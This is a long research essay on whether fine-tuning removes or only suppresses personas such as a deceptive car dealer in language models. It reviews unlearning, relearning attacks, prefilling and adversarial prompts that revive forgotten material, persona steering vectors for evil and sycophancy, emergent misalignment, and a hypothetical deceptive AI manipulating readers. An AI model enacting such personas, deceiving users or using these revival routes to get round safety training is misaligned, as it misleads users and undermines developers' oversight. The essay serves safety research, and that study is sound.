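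Bengio and colleagues require a training objective with exactly one minimum, the posterior Pₙ. But they define a Predictor as an assignment of probabilities to queries, so the minimum fixes only the network's answers, and many different settings of the weights could produce them. In the example of the one-sided text, the overall probability of the text is 0.038. A network could reach this number by working out what each character would write and averaging, or by memorizing it.

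A network could memorize its way through a narrow set of questions without representing anyone. Memorizing becomes impractical as the questions become more varied, and then keeping track of who is writing is again the efficient way to get the probabilities right. So a posterior objective permits a network without characters, at least on narrow tasks, but doesn't favour one. A pretrained network starts out with the characters. Once its outputs match the target, the gradient of the loss is zero, so the loss stops changing the weights, whatever else they can still do. Only something outside the objective, such as a penalty on large weights, would keep changing them.

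### Whether characters are separate components

The derivation assumes that a language model's output distribution is a sum over characters. In one sense this is always true, because we can split a distribution by any variable we can define jointly with the text. But the split isn't unique, and the network may compute the total without computing the parts.

Suppose each statement a model makes is false half of the time. Half of its characters might always lie and the other half never lie, or it might have one character who lies at random. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from one statement, but they can from two, because both statements are false half of the time in the first case and a quarter of the time in the second. A claim that a model contains characters is therefore partly a claim about how consistent its writing is over a longer text, which can be measured.

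Sorting the sum by author is also too simple. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a capable language model can't be simulating only one actor at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings and on each other. On this view, *c* should stand for a whole situation. The two numerical examples still hold, because Bayes' rule reweights situations just as it reweights people. But the advocate now appears in many terms of the sum instead of one, so lowering the weight of some situations leaves advocates in the others.

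Research on model internals suggests that characters share parts. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction for the trait "evil" in a model's activations and broke it down into finer features, including insults and psychological manipulation. Those features also respond to examples of the same behavior in pretraining text. In the formula, one character's weight can fall by a factor of 20,000 while the others keep exactly the same proportions to each other. A network with shared parts seems unlikely to produce such an exact change. Training against the advocate's flattery might also weaken a novelist's ability to write a flatterer. But any part that the advocate shares with characters the model still needs is likely to stay, so suppression is more plausible than removal.

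The network might also choose characters by some rule other than Bayes'. Marks and colleagues describe one possibility, the router view, in which post-training gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing which character to write as. If developers trained a model to hold users' attention, this mechanism could try one character after another until a user responded, even though none of the characters had that aim. The weight on each character would then depend on what was rewarded in training, and calculating it from priors and likelihoods would give the wrong answer.

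Marks and colleagues judge the strict claim that fine-tuning is simply conditioning to be somewhat too strong for the evidence. The studies they cite on whether post-training teaches anything new have mixed results. In one, models had trouble learning encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly selects among existing abilities. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch, which reweighting alone wouldn't explain.

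The formula predicts that, at the optimum of a KL-regularized objective, two texts with the same reward keep the relative probability they had under the reference model. A researcher could easily test this by comparing the log-probabilities of many such pairs before and after training. If the ratios stayed about the same in contexts unlike the training data, 0.83 would be a reasonable forecast, even for a network with no separate components inside. If they changed a lot, the calculation would be a poor guide to that network.

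### Outcomes that a deceptive author explains best

In the first example, Y was a text that somebody had really written. People can also condition a model on a result they want to see, which makes the same reweighting more dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses this at length for both fine-tuned and prompted models.

In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong chess game was an exceptional human player. By 2022, it was a computer. Similarly, someone might condition a model on a complete solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, appearing within a year. Human researchers are unlikely to produce one that quickly. A deceptive AI publishing a false solution to manipulate its readers is also unlikely, but it might be the more likely source. In that case, an accurate model would write its best guess at what that AI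 would say. This can be dangerous even if the model isn't especially capable and wasn't trained on text by such an AI, as long as it assigns some probability to the AI's existence.

The posterior probability of a deceptive AI depends on how its prior compares with the probability that the observations would occur without it. A sufficiently powerful deceptive AI that knew which observations people would condition on could make them appear, so their likelihood given such an AI is close to 1. Suppose the model assigns this AI a prior of one in a million. Its posterior is then about 1% if the desired observations would otherwise have a probability of one in ten thousand, and about 99% if they would otherwise have a probability of one in a hundred million. Further observations can't reduce the posterior to zero, because the AI could have faked those too.

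*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers several remedies and finds gaps in most of them. Adding a disaster that destroys chip factories makes new AIs less likely but does nothing about one that already exists. Splitting the research into many small requests can make each one probable enough to be safe, but the risk accumulates. If each request has an independent probability *p* of drawing on a deceptive author, one should expect to meet that author within about 1/*p* requests. Feeding each result into the next request is worse, because a large body of research that appears overnight is an improbable observation.

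Most of this is reasoning about future models, and it has little empirical support. When asked who wrote an article about AI that it had just produced, a GPT-3.5 model answered "an AI writer". But OpenAI had fine-tuned that model to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI, and the same prompts gave different outputs when the researchers tried them again later. The Bayesian step of the argument is still sound, and it applies to any sampler whose target is a language model's own posterior. Training on records of real events should mostly avoid the problem, since ordinary causes explain them well enough. The problem returns when a user asks such a sampler for the reasoning that led to a result nobody has achieved.

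### A target over statements instead of texts

Hu and colleagues build their target from the probabilities a language model assigns to text, so the advocate appears in it as a possible writer of the explanation. In Bengio and colleagues' target, the advocate appears as the subject of a statement, such as "The person who wrote this advertisement would praise the car whatever its condition." Contextualization, which records who said what, is meant to keep the advertisement separate from its explanation. With the same priors and likelihoods, the advocate's posterior probability is 0.53 under both targets. The text sampler therefore writes as the advocate 53% of the time, while the Predictor gives the statement about the advertiser a probability of 0.53. When someone asks about the car, the Predictor should discount the advertisement accordingly.

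This target also preserves support, because Bengio and colleagues require a prior above zero for every causal model in their framework. A hypothesis in which somebody is lying therefore keeps some probability unless the data rule it out. They accept that Pₙ may contain models of malicious agents, but argue that this does not make Pₙ a malicious agent. If a malicious agent were the best explanation of the data, a text sampler would start writing as that agent. An honest Predictor would instead give a high probability to the harm that the agent causes, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

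An accurate Predictor would even retain the information needed to write as any of the characters. Bengio and colleagues claim that one could, in principle, recover ordinary next-token prediction from it. Given an opening, one asks for the probability that the document continues with a particular token. Repeating this for every token gives the same distribution that a language model would output, which could be used to write the dealer's lines one token at a time. Bengio and colleagues offer this as a reason to think that their design loses no predictive power, but they haven't verified that current training methods achieve this. If they are right, the posterior they aim for is incompatible with removing the characters altogether. A Predictor has to model a liar to estimate how far to discount what he says.

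Contextualization should change the output that a user gets by default. That may be enough for a network trained from scratch, but a fine-tuned language model has already learned other formats. Bengio and colleagues propose testing a Predictor with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what somebody claimed. A fine-tuned model could pass every such test and still continue the opening of a novel about a car dealer as it did before fine-tuning, because neither the tests nor the training would include ordinary pages of fiction.

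## Removal, suppression and the tests that tell them apart

Whether a fine-tuned sampler has lost the car dealer character depends on what remains in its weights, and we can't read that from them directly. The terms "removed" and "suppressed" are therefore useful only if we can distinguish them by experiment.

### Two ends of a scale

The strictest definition comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen material. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, consider questions whose answers nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure fully removes the fact if and only if

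I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true date had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would then be no different, apart from the randomness of training. A procedure that falls short of this has left some of the information in the weights, however hard it is to get out.

A character is harder to isolate than a date. A model that has read about cars, debts and white lies could reconstruct much of the dealer without ever having seen his novel, so there is no single piece of information whose absence would count as his removal. The cost of bringing him back is easier to measure. Train a model on samples of his writing, and let N be the number of steps before it writes as him to some fixed standard. Do this for the fine-tuned model, for the original pretrained model, and for a control, which is a comparable model that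 never had the character. Then

s = log(N_tuned / N_original) / log(N_control / N_original)

is 0 if fine-tuning made the character no harder to restore, and 1 if it left the model no better placed than the control.

If fine-tuning has only suppressed the character, *s* should be close to 0, because the representations that support him are still there. If fine-tuning has removed those representations, *s* should be close to 1. The logarithm is only a convenience that counts every doubling of its argument equally.

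Real models can fall anywhere between removal and suppression. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) follows the straight line in weight space from an original model to its unlearned version. Along that line, the model stops reciting the target text before it loses the underlying knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues blend a suppressed model's weights with random noise, then retrain it to imitate its earlier outputs. The amount of noise determines how well the model resists relearning, so they can choose where it falls between the two. The low-rank adapters in Hu and colleagues' experiments are an extreme case of suppression, since anyone can undo it by deleting the adapters.

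### Recognising, predicting and enacting

"Simulating a character" can mean three things. A model recognises a dishonest car dealer if it can tell from a text that the speaker is hiding a fault in the car he is selling. It predicts him if it assigns accurate probabilities to what he would say or do next. It enacts him if his aims and manner determine the model's own output. If a user asks whether anything is wrong with the car, a model that enacts the dealer would answer "Runs like new", while a model that only recognises and predicts him would answer that the gearbox is failing, and could add that the dealer would deny it.

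Fine-tuning can stop a model from writing a kind of text well before the model loses the ability to make use of it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable rules for writing each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The other half soon almost disappeared from what the networks wrote. But when those rules appeared earlier in a text, the networks still used them to predict what came next, with close to the best possible accuracy. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. Similarly, a network trained on English and French, then on English alone, stopped writing French well before it lost the ability to make use of French text.

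A scientist model should not lose all three capacities. A Predictor has to model liars to discount what they say, and a guardrail that couldn't predict a schemer would underestimate the harm he might do. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between predicting an agent and being one, so fine-tuning could usefully remove enacting at most.

A model that predicts a character well may need only a small change to write as him. In an ordinary language model, the probability of "Runs like new" as the next words is also the probability that the model will write them. When Luo and colleagues' networks stopped writing with the deleted rules, they also became worse at predicting text that continued with those rules. The Predictor is supposed to separate prediction from writing by format, but a short program could still write the dealer's lines by querying it token by token, without changing its weights.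 A fine-tuned network's estimate of what the dealer would say might also affect its answer about the car through some internal route.

Some evidence suggests the internal change is larger than this makes it sound. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared an instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model in three settings: as the default Assistant, in four assigned roles (including a janitor and a dog), and writing stories about characters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many learned directions called features. In the middle layer they examined, the Assistant shared 44 features with the assigned roles but only 7 with the stories. If writing about a character and speaking as one use different features, training could weaken one ability and leave the other intact.

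However, Danilov and colleagues kept only about 500 of nearly 70,000 features, and one of their filters discarded any feature that was about equally active in every setting. That filter probably removed features that represent general knowledge of how a frightened or dishonest person talks. We therefore can't infer from the small overlap how much machinery the settings share.

A model can also enact a character to different degrees. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, suggest that post-training can take a model from treating a character as separate from itself to treating the character's words as its own actions. They found that models trained as assistants are more certain of the next token when reading their own replies than when reading another model's replies to the same prompts. This gap is largest for the default Assistant and absent in the base model they compared.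 Fine-tuning may therefore change how the model relates to a character as well as how often the character appears. Taking the same measurement on a posterior sampler before and after its training would be an easy way to look for this change.

### Testing what the model writes

The first test is the model's ordinary behaviour. If it answers users' factual questions with sales talk, that is enough to show that it can enact a salesman. A salesman who lies in a story the user requested is weaker evidence, because the model may only be depicting him.

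If the dealer never appears, that is only weak evidence that he has been removed from the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model that had been trained to forget an author's full name. When researchers asked for the name and supplied the opening words of the answer, the model completed it correctly about 90% of the time. The training had mostly suppressed the usual form of the reply. A sampler that has learned never to begin in the dealer's voice might likewise continue in it if someone else writes his first line.

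If a sampler assigns the dealer's lines a lower probability than a model never trained on them would, it is probably suppressing them. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with a model retrained without the unwanted text. Methods that directly lower the text's probability lower it too far, with a KL divergence from the retrained model of 0.7 to 1.2 on one benchmark. Methods that aim to restore the distribution the model would have had without the text reach about 0.1.

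Varied prompting means trying to elicit the character with other formats, other languages, fictional framings or token strings optimized by a search algorithm. Success shows that the character can be reached without changing the weights, but failure is hard to interpret because nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger mention an unlearning method that withstood many automated attacks but later failed against handwritten prompts.

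A successful attack can mislead too, if the prompt supplies the knowledge it seems to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show how this could happen with an attack that restored nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Each question has four options, so an answer takes two bits to specify, and 55% of the answers take about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The attack used a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, which can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle the string could have contained those answers.

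In the same way, a prompt with several pages of the dealer's dialogue could teach a model to imitate him. Giving the control the same prompt accounts for this. Short prompts are also more informative than long ones, because if a single line brings back a detailed and consistent character, most of the detail must have come from the weights.

### Testing the activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. For a scientist model, this is weak evidence that a simulated character survives, because a probe that detects lying by a document's author shows only that the model recognizes lying, which an accurate Predictor must do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes probes that separately decode what a story's protagonist believes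 and what the reader knows to be true, a distinction that an accurate Predictor also needs.

The information may also have no effect on the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for this by deleting a property from the activations and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. How well a probe could read a property was uncorrelated with how much deleting it changed the predictions. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features that a probe relied on overlapped only weakly with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Deleting the shared features changed the answers much more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

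A probe may detect something other than the property it is named for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained to detect lies by models instructed to be honest or deceptive. The probes still distinguished the two instructions when the model's text made no claim that could be a lie. Similarly, a "dealer" probe trained on stories with dealers might respond to mentions of cars and money.

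Deeb and Roger point out that a simple probe can miss information that is in the weights but doesn't show up in the activations under test. Fine-tuning can also move a representation without destroying it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that harmful training had rotated the direction that separates true from false statements in a 70-billion-parameter model. The cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 would mean no change. They therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. A researcher who reused the old probe might wrongly conclude that the representation was gone.

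Sturgeon and colleagues used their new probes to compare what models said with how they represented it. A model fine-tuned to answer as historical figures such as Darwin kept up the identity in 98% of its answers. But its representations of false claims that the figure would have believed moved only 0.05 of the way from its typical false statement to its typical true one. More intensive character training moved them 0.12 of the way, and training that made the model broadly malicious moved false claims about historical evils 0.28 of the way. When challenged, the models from these last two kinds of training defended their false claims at similar rates, 62% and 56%. Similar behaviour can therefore accompany quite different internal changes, though Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track something like plausibility instead of belief.

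Steering intervenes in the activations instead of only reading them. While the model runs, researchers replace an activation *h* with

h′ = h + αv

where *v* is a direction associated with a trait and α sets the strength. If this makes a fine-tuned model write like the dealer, its later layers can still turn that direction into his kind of speech. That is better evidence than a probe gives, since it concerns cause and effect. It still doesn't show that the model ever produces such an activation by itself.

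Steering can also create a trait, by pushing the network into a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example for a related method, which copies part of one activation into another. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius *r* centred on the origin, including one at (*r*, 0) and another at (0, *r*). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the circle, at a distance of √2 · *r* from the centre. An activation outside the circle can trigger hidden pathways that produce the behaviour the researcher hoped to see. Keeping edits small doesn't rule this out, because a learned intervention can activate a dormant pathway without exceeding the natural scale of activations, as *Whose Effect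 Is It?* (2026) explains.

Steering with other vectors of the same length is a useful control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports tests of vectors that represent simple word tasks. In a Llama model, the vector for the right task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, and none of four other vectors exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.54, but three comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Testing only the right vector would have shown a convincing effect in both models. For a character, researchers should also steer the control model. If it too starts to sound like the dealer, the vector itself may be producing the character.

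### Relearning and its control

Relearning tests train a model further and measure how quickly the missing behaviour returns. Fast recovery suggests that the supporting representations were still there. But Deeb and Roger object that without a baseline, nobody knows whether a given number of training steps is large or small.

Suppose that the fine-tuned model needs 50 steps of training to write as the dealer to the chosen standard, the pretrained model needs 60, and a control that lacked the capacity needs 5,000. The pretrained model could already write as him, so its 60 steps measure the training needed to make him the default rather than to learn who he is. The control needs 83 times as many, so the test can distinguish models that already had the capacity from those that did not. If the control had needed only 70, the dealer would be easy to teach to any model, and we could not infer from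 the fine-tuned model's 50 steps what it had kept.

The fine-tuned model needs a hundredth of the control's training, so it has kept most of what makes the dealer quick to learn. If the control is otherwise comparable, this is strong evidence against removal. The fine-tuned model needs 50 steps and the original needs 60, so fine-tuning did not make him measurably harder to restore (*s* is about −0.04). The ten-step difference could easily be noise, so it is not good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened him. None of these results show that he influences the model's answers now.

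If relearning took 800 steps, *s* would be about 0.59, a partial loss. If it took 4,500, *s* would be about 0.98, which looks like removal but might have another cause. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) trains models to relearn slowly, so slowness alone can come from an obstacle to training. One check is to teach both the fine-tuned model and the original an unrelated new character. If the fine-tuned model learns that character more slowly too, it has become harder to train in general. A score well above 1 would also point to an obstacle, because losing a character completely shouldn't make a model slower to learn him than one that never had him.

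A model can learn new things from the relearning data as well as recover what was suppressed. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, it improved on questions about other, unrelated invented authors, even though the model predated the questions. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing only on others that are independent of them. Characters overlap too much for this to work cleanly, since practice at writing one liar will help any model write another. The control therefore has to go through the same training.

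Good controls are hard to make for a trait like deception. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, but a language is fairly easy to filter out. Deception runs through novels, news and court reports, and a model trained without any of it would differ from the original in many other ways. A more practical experiment would use an invented character with an odd combination of traits. Researchers could include his writing in one small model's pretraining data and leave it out of another's, fine-tune both into posterior samplers, and compare how fast each learns to imitate him. They should add the writing during pretraining because Deeb and Roger's results suggest that material added in a later fine-tuning phase can make unlearning look more robust than it is. The result would still concern only one planted character, and a general capacity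 for deception might be harder to remove.

The results of relearning tests also depend on the settings. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the examples were in the same format as the unlearning data. Lee and colleagues ran their tests at several learning rates and reported the fastest recovery, which is the right choice for testing whether the capacity is still there.

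### If nothing realistic revives the character

Someone might object that if no input the model will ever receive brings the dealer back, it makes no practical difference whether his representations were removed from the weights or only suppressed.

Even then, the distinction has observable consequences. Two models that give identical answers may need different amounts of training to recover the lost material, perhaps 50 steps for one and 5,000 for the other. Further training is part of realistic use, since developers update their models, adapt them to customers' tasks and sometimes release the weights. This training does not have to target the lost material to restore it. Feng and colleagues cite a case in which five examples from outside that material restored nearly all of a model's supposedly forgotten knowledge.

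Testers also have to guess before deployment which inputs are realistic. Users paste in documents that no tester thought of, and some users deliberately look for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their safety argument, so it cannot show that such queries would not revive a character.

The objection does hold for a system whose weights never change or leave the developer's control, and whose inputs all follow a narrow format that developers have tested thoroughly. For that system, suppression could work as well as removal. A guardrail that answers only one kind of question might come close to meeting these conditions, but a model that researchers keep fine-tuning would not.

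## Persona representations before and after post-training

Turning a language model into a chat assistant is the best-studied case of taking a network that can write as many characters and training it to write mostly as one. Several groups have compared models' internal representations of characters before and after this training. None of them trained a posterior sampler, so their results are only indirect evidence about Scientist AI.

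### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a trait, such as malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the difference between the model's average activations on text that shows the trait and on text that does not.

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed the method for assistants, which follow instructions. Because base models don't, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a man called Alex, either as someone who sets out to cause suffering or as someone with a strong ethical compass. The model then continues a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". A second language model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 on both how well it expresses the intended character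 and how coherent it is. The study keeps only continuations that score above 50 on both.

For the rest, the researchers record the activations at one layer while the model writes, average them over the text, and subtract:

v = h̄₊ − h̄₋

Here h̄₊ is the average for the malicious Alex and h̄₋ is the average for the kind one. Both sets of text are about wallets and neighbours, so subtracting one average from the other should cancel most of that shared content and leave the difference in character.

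For steering, they scale the vector to the typical size of the activations *h* at that layer before adding it:

h′ = h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

μ is the average length of an activation at that layer, so *c* = 0.5 adds a push half as long as a typical activation, which is a strong intervention. They report how far this raises the trait score on 20 new, neutral prompts. As controls, they also steered base checkpoints with random directions and with vectors built from the same texts after shuffling the labels. Both controls had effects near zero, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger.

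### Four traits through the training of OLMo-3

The developers of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, published checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from throughout its pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined 17 of them, ranging from 4 billion tokens into pretraining to the end at 6.1 trillion. They looked for four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor.

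The text from the two earliest checkpoints was too poor, or showed too little of the trait, to yield any vectors. At 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, three of the four vectors already steered the checkpoint they came from, raising its scores by 9.7 points for evil, 12.1 for sycophancy and 16.9 for impoliteness. The humour vector took effect later and remained weak, adding about 5 points even in the finished base model. The method needs a checkpoint that can produce coherent text, so the representations may have formed even earlier.

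OLMo-3's post-training has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that can be checked automatically. The researchers took vectors from the base model and added them to the model produced by each stage. The table shows how many points the vector from the finished base model added to the trait score.

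| Trait | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophantic | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impolite | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| Humorous | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

All twelve effects are statistically significant. After all three post-training stages, the later layers still turn a direction from the base model into the matching behaviour, which would be surprising if post-training had removed the representations and built new ones. DPO roughly halved the effect for every trait except sycophancy. Reinforcement learning changed little except the effect for humour, which was already small. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training adjusts how strongly it is expressed, with most of the suppression occurring during DPO.

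Their claim that very early vectors still steer the finished assistant is weaker than it sounds. The evil vector from 12.6 billion tokens raises the assistant's score by 0.09 points out of 100, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. No impoliteness vector has a significant effect on the assistant until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining. Only sycophancy transfers well from the start, at 4.7 points. The early directions also differ from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. But fine-tuning starts from the finished base model, so the survival of characters depends on the final vectors, which do transfer.

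Impoliteness also shows how a trait can seem to vanish if researchers examine only the fine-tuned model. A vector extracted after supervised fine-tuning raised impoliteness by only 2.5 points, which could be chance, while the base model's vector raised it by 20 points in the same fine-tuned model. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different layers and strengths. However, a vector extracted after DPO raised impoliteness by 17.8 points, and DPO seems unlikely to have taught the model to be rude.

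A replication used Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, whose first public checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Vectors from its finished base model raised the assistant's sycophancy by 29.8 points and its impoliteness by 28.7, but evil by only 4.5. The same evil vector added 14 points in the base model, even at a lower steering strength. Post-training seems to have dampened evil in Apertus much more than the other two traits, so the survival of one trait is weak evidence that another will survive.

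### What a transferred vector leaves open

The researchers supplied the activation, as in any steering test, so a transferred vector doesn't show that the assistant would write anything malicious on its own. Even the base model scored under 2 out of 100 for evil without steering.

Adding a large vector might be enough to make the assistant malicious, whatever the vector's direction. The failed early vector is a useful, if accidental, control for this. It had the same length as the final evil vector and was added at the same layer of the same assistant, but it did almost nothing, so a vector of that length isn't enough by itself. A model that had never learned about malice would be a better control, but the study didn't include one.

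The effects also varied widely around the averages. In one test on the base model, the evil vector added 11 points on average, with a standard deviation of 26. The vector probably left most answers nearly unchanged and made a minority vicious.

Evil also has more than one direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an evil vector separately from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, but each generally worked on the other kinds of text too. The story vector raised evil in dialogue by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector. A developer who deleted one of these directions to erase the character might well leave the others working.

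### Roles in base models and assistants

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole roles instead of traits. They prompted three assistants, built on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, to answer questions as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to professionals such as reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant was close to the professional end. The Assistant Axis is their name for the difference in activations between the default assistant and the average role.

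They ran the Gemma assistant's role-played answers through the Gemma base model to test whether post-training had created this arrangement. The main directions were nearly identical in the two models. Because the base model was processing text that the assistant had written, this test shows that both networks represent the same differences between characters when reading. It is weaker evidence about how either network plays a character.

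In a second test, Lu and colleagues gave Gemma and Llama base models openings such as "My job is to" and steered them towards the assistant end of the axis. The steered models more often wrote as helpful people such as therapists and consultants, and less often described a religious purpose. The direction that marks the assistant after post-training is therefore already linked to helpful humans in the base model. Post-training seems to build the assistant largely from characters the base model could already write.

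The model can still produce characters other than the assistant after post-training. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named the company that developed it. But it claimed to have been born in São Paulo when they steered its activations away from the assistant persona.

Prompts alone can also bring characters out. When instructed to adopt a harmful persona, the three assistants gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone. This test left the models' activations unedited, so it provides some of the evidence that steering experiments can't. The models also moved away from the assistant end during conversations about a user's emotional troubles or about AI self-awareness, without any instruction to play a role. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model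 to its assistant persona. But developers train assistants to follow instructions, which may make personas easier to call up. The same prompts might work less well on a posterior sampler without that training.

### The toxic persona in emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature inside GPT-4o that helps explain this effect. They trained copies of the model on 6,000 requests in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, each paired with a wrong answer, and then asked the copies questions from other fields. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

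Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and steered the model with each. Of the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, the strongest responds in pretraining text mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they call it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced malice in the misaligned copies. In their main comparison, the rise in this feature's activity distinguished all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones.

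Wang and colleagues suggest that the narrow training works by activating this feature, much as the persona selection model would predict. Strengthening a bad character makes wrong answers more likely, along with that character's other bad behavior. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a single score conveys much less information than thousands of written examples, they take this result as a sign that the training draws on an existing representation. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, though, so no single feature accounts for the whole change.

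The toxic persona can also become more active before the network visibly misbehaves. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature's activity had risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A network that behaves well in tests may therefore have moved towards a character that the tests don't detect.

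Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After only 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned after the same number of steps. Some other kinds of misbehaviour became less common but hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that retraining in a different field from the one that caused the misalignment may mostly suppress the spread of the misbehaviour without undoing its source.

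Thirty-five steps seem far too few to remove a character learned over the whole of pretraining. Most likely they brought its activity back down. A relearning test could check this by training the repaired model on insecure code again and comparing the number of steps needed with the number needed the first time. Wang and colleagues point out that their fine-tuning was brief, so the internal representations probably stayed similar enough for one autoencoder to describe the model both before and after. Longer training could change the representations more, so the result may not extend to it.

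### Whether a character changes what the model represents as true

A surviving character would do more damage in Scientist AI if it could change the system's estimates of what is true as well as its way of speaking. Sturgeon and colleagues probed a model fine-tuned to answer as historical figures such as Darwin and found that it represented the figures' false beliefs almost as it had before the fine-tuning.

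The model's behaviour fits that reading. When challenged, it stood by only 14% of the false claims its character would have believed, compared with 65% of the true ones. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character. When a later question depended on one of the false beliefs, the model reasoned from that belief about a third of the time. In contrast, the model that had been made broadly malicious by harmful training reasoned from its false claims 82% of the time.

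Intensive character training changed the model more than the lighter fine-tuning did. It combined training on preferred and rejected answers with fine-tuning on self-descriptions written in character. Besides defending its character's false beliefs far more often, the 70-billion-parameter model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. The direction separating true from false statements also moved further. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.40, compared with 0.82 after the lighter fine-tuning.

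Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that light role-play training leads a model to adopt a character it already contains, whereas the training behind emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. The representation of truth moved less when they trained models on benign characters than under emergent misalignment, even with the same recipe and number of examples, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

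This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who trace emergent misalignment to a persona the model learned in pretraining, but both could be right. If training makes an existing character active in nearly every context, it may also change how the model represents claims that the character would endorse. The two groups studied different models with different tools, and neither group's results show whether training changed the model's worldview or just made a character always active.

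Ideally, a character that survived in a posterior sampler would resemble the lightly trained Darwin. The network could still write as him, but its estimate of whether a statement is true would hardly depend on whether he was speaking. Researchers could test this by training a truth probe on the finished sampler, then scoring the same statements with and without a prompt that evokes a character.

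## How fine-tuning suppresses, erases and restores earlier behaviour

Post-training left OLMo-3's persona representations usable, but a longer run might have made them unusable. To find out when fine-tuning destroys a representation, researchers need to know exactly what a network had learned beforehand and track it throughout fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues did both with their artificial grammar. The rules they deleted disappeared from the networks' output long before the networks lost the ability to interpret them.

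### A grammar with half of its rules deleted

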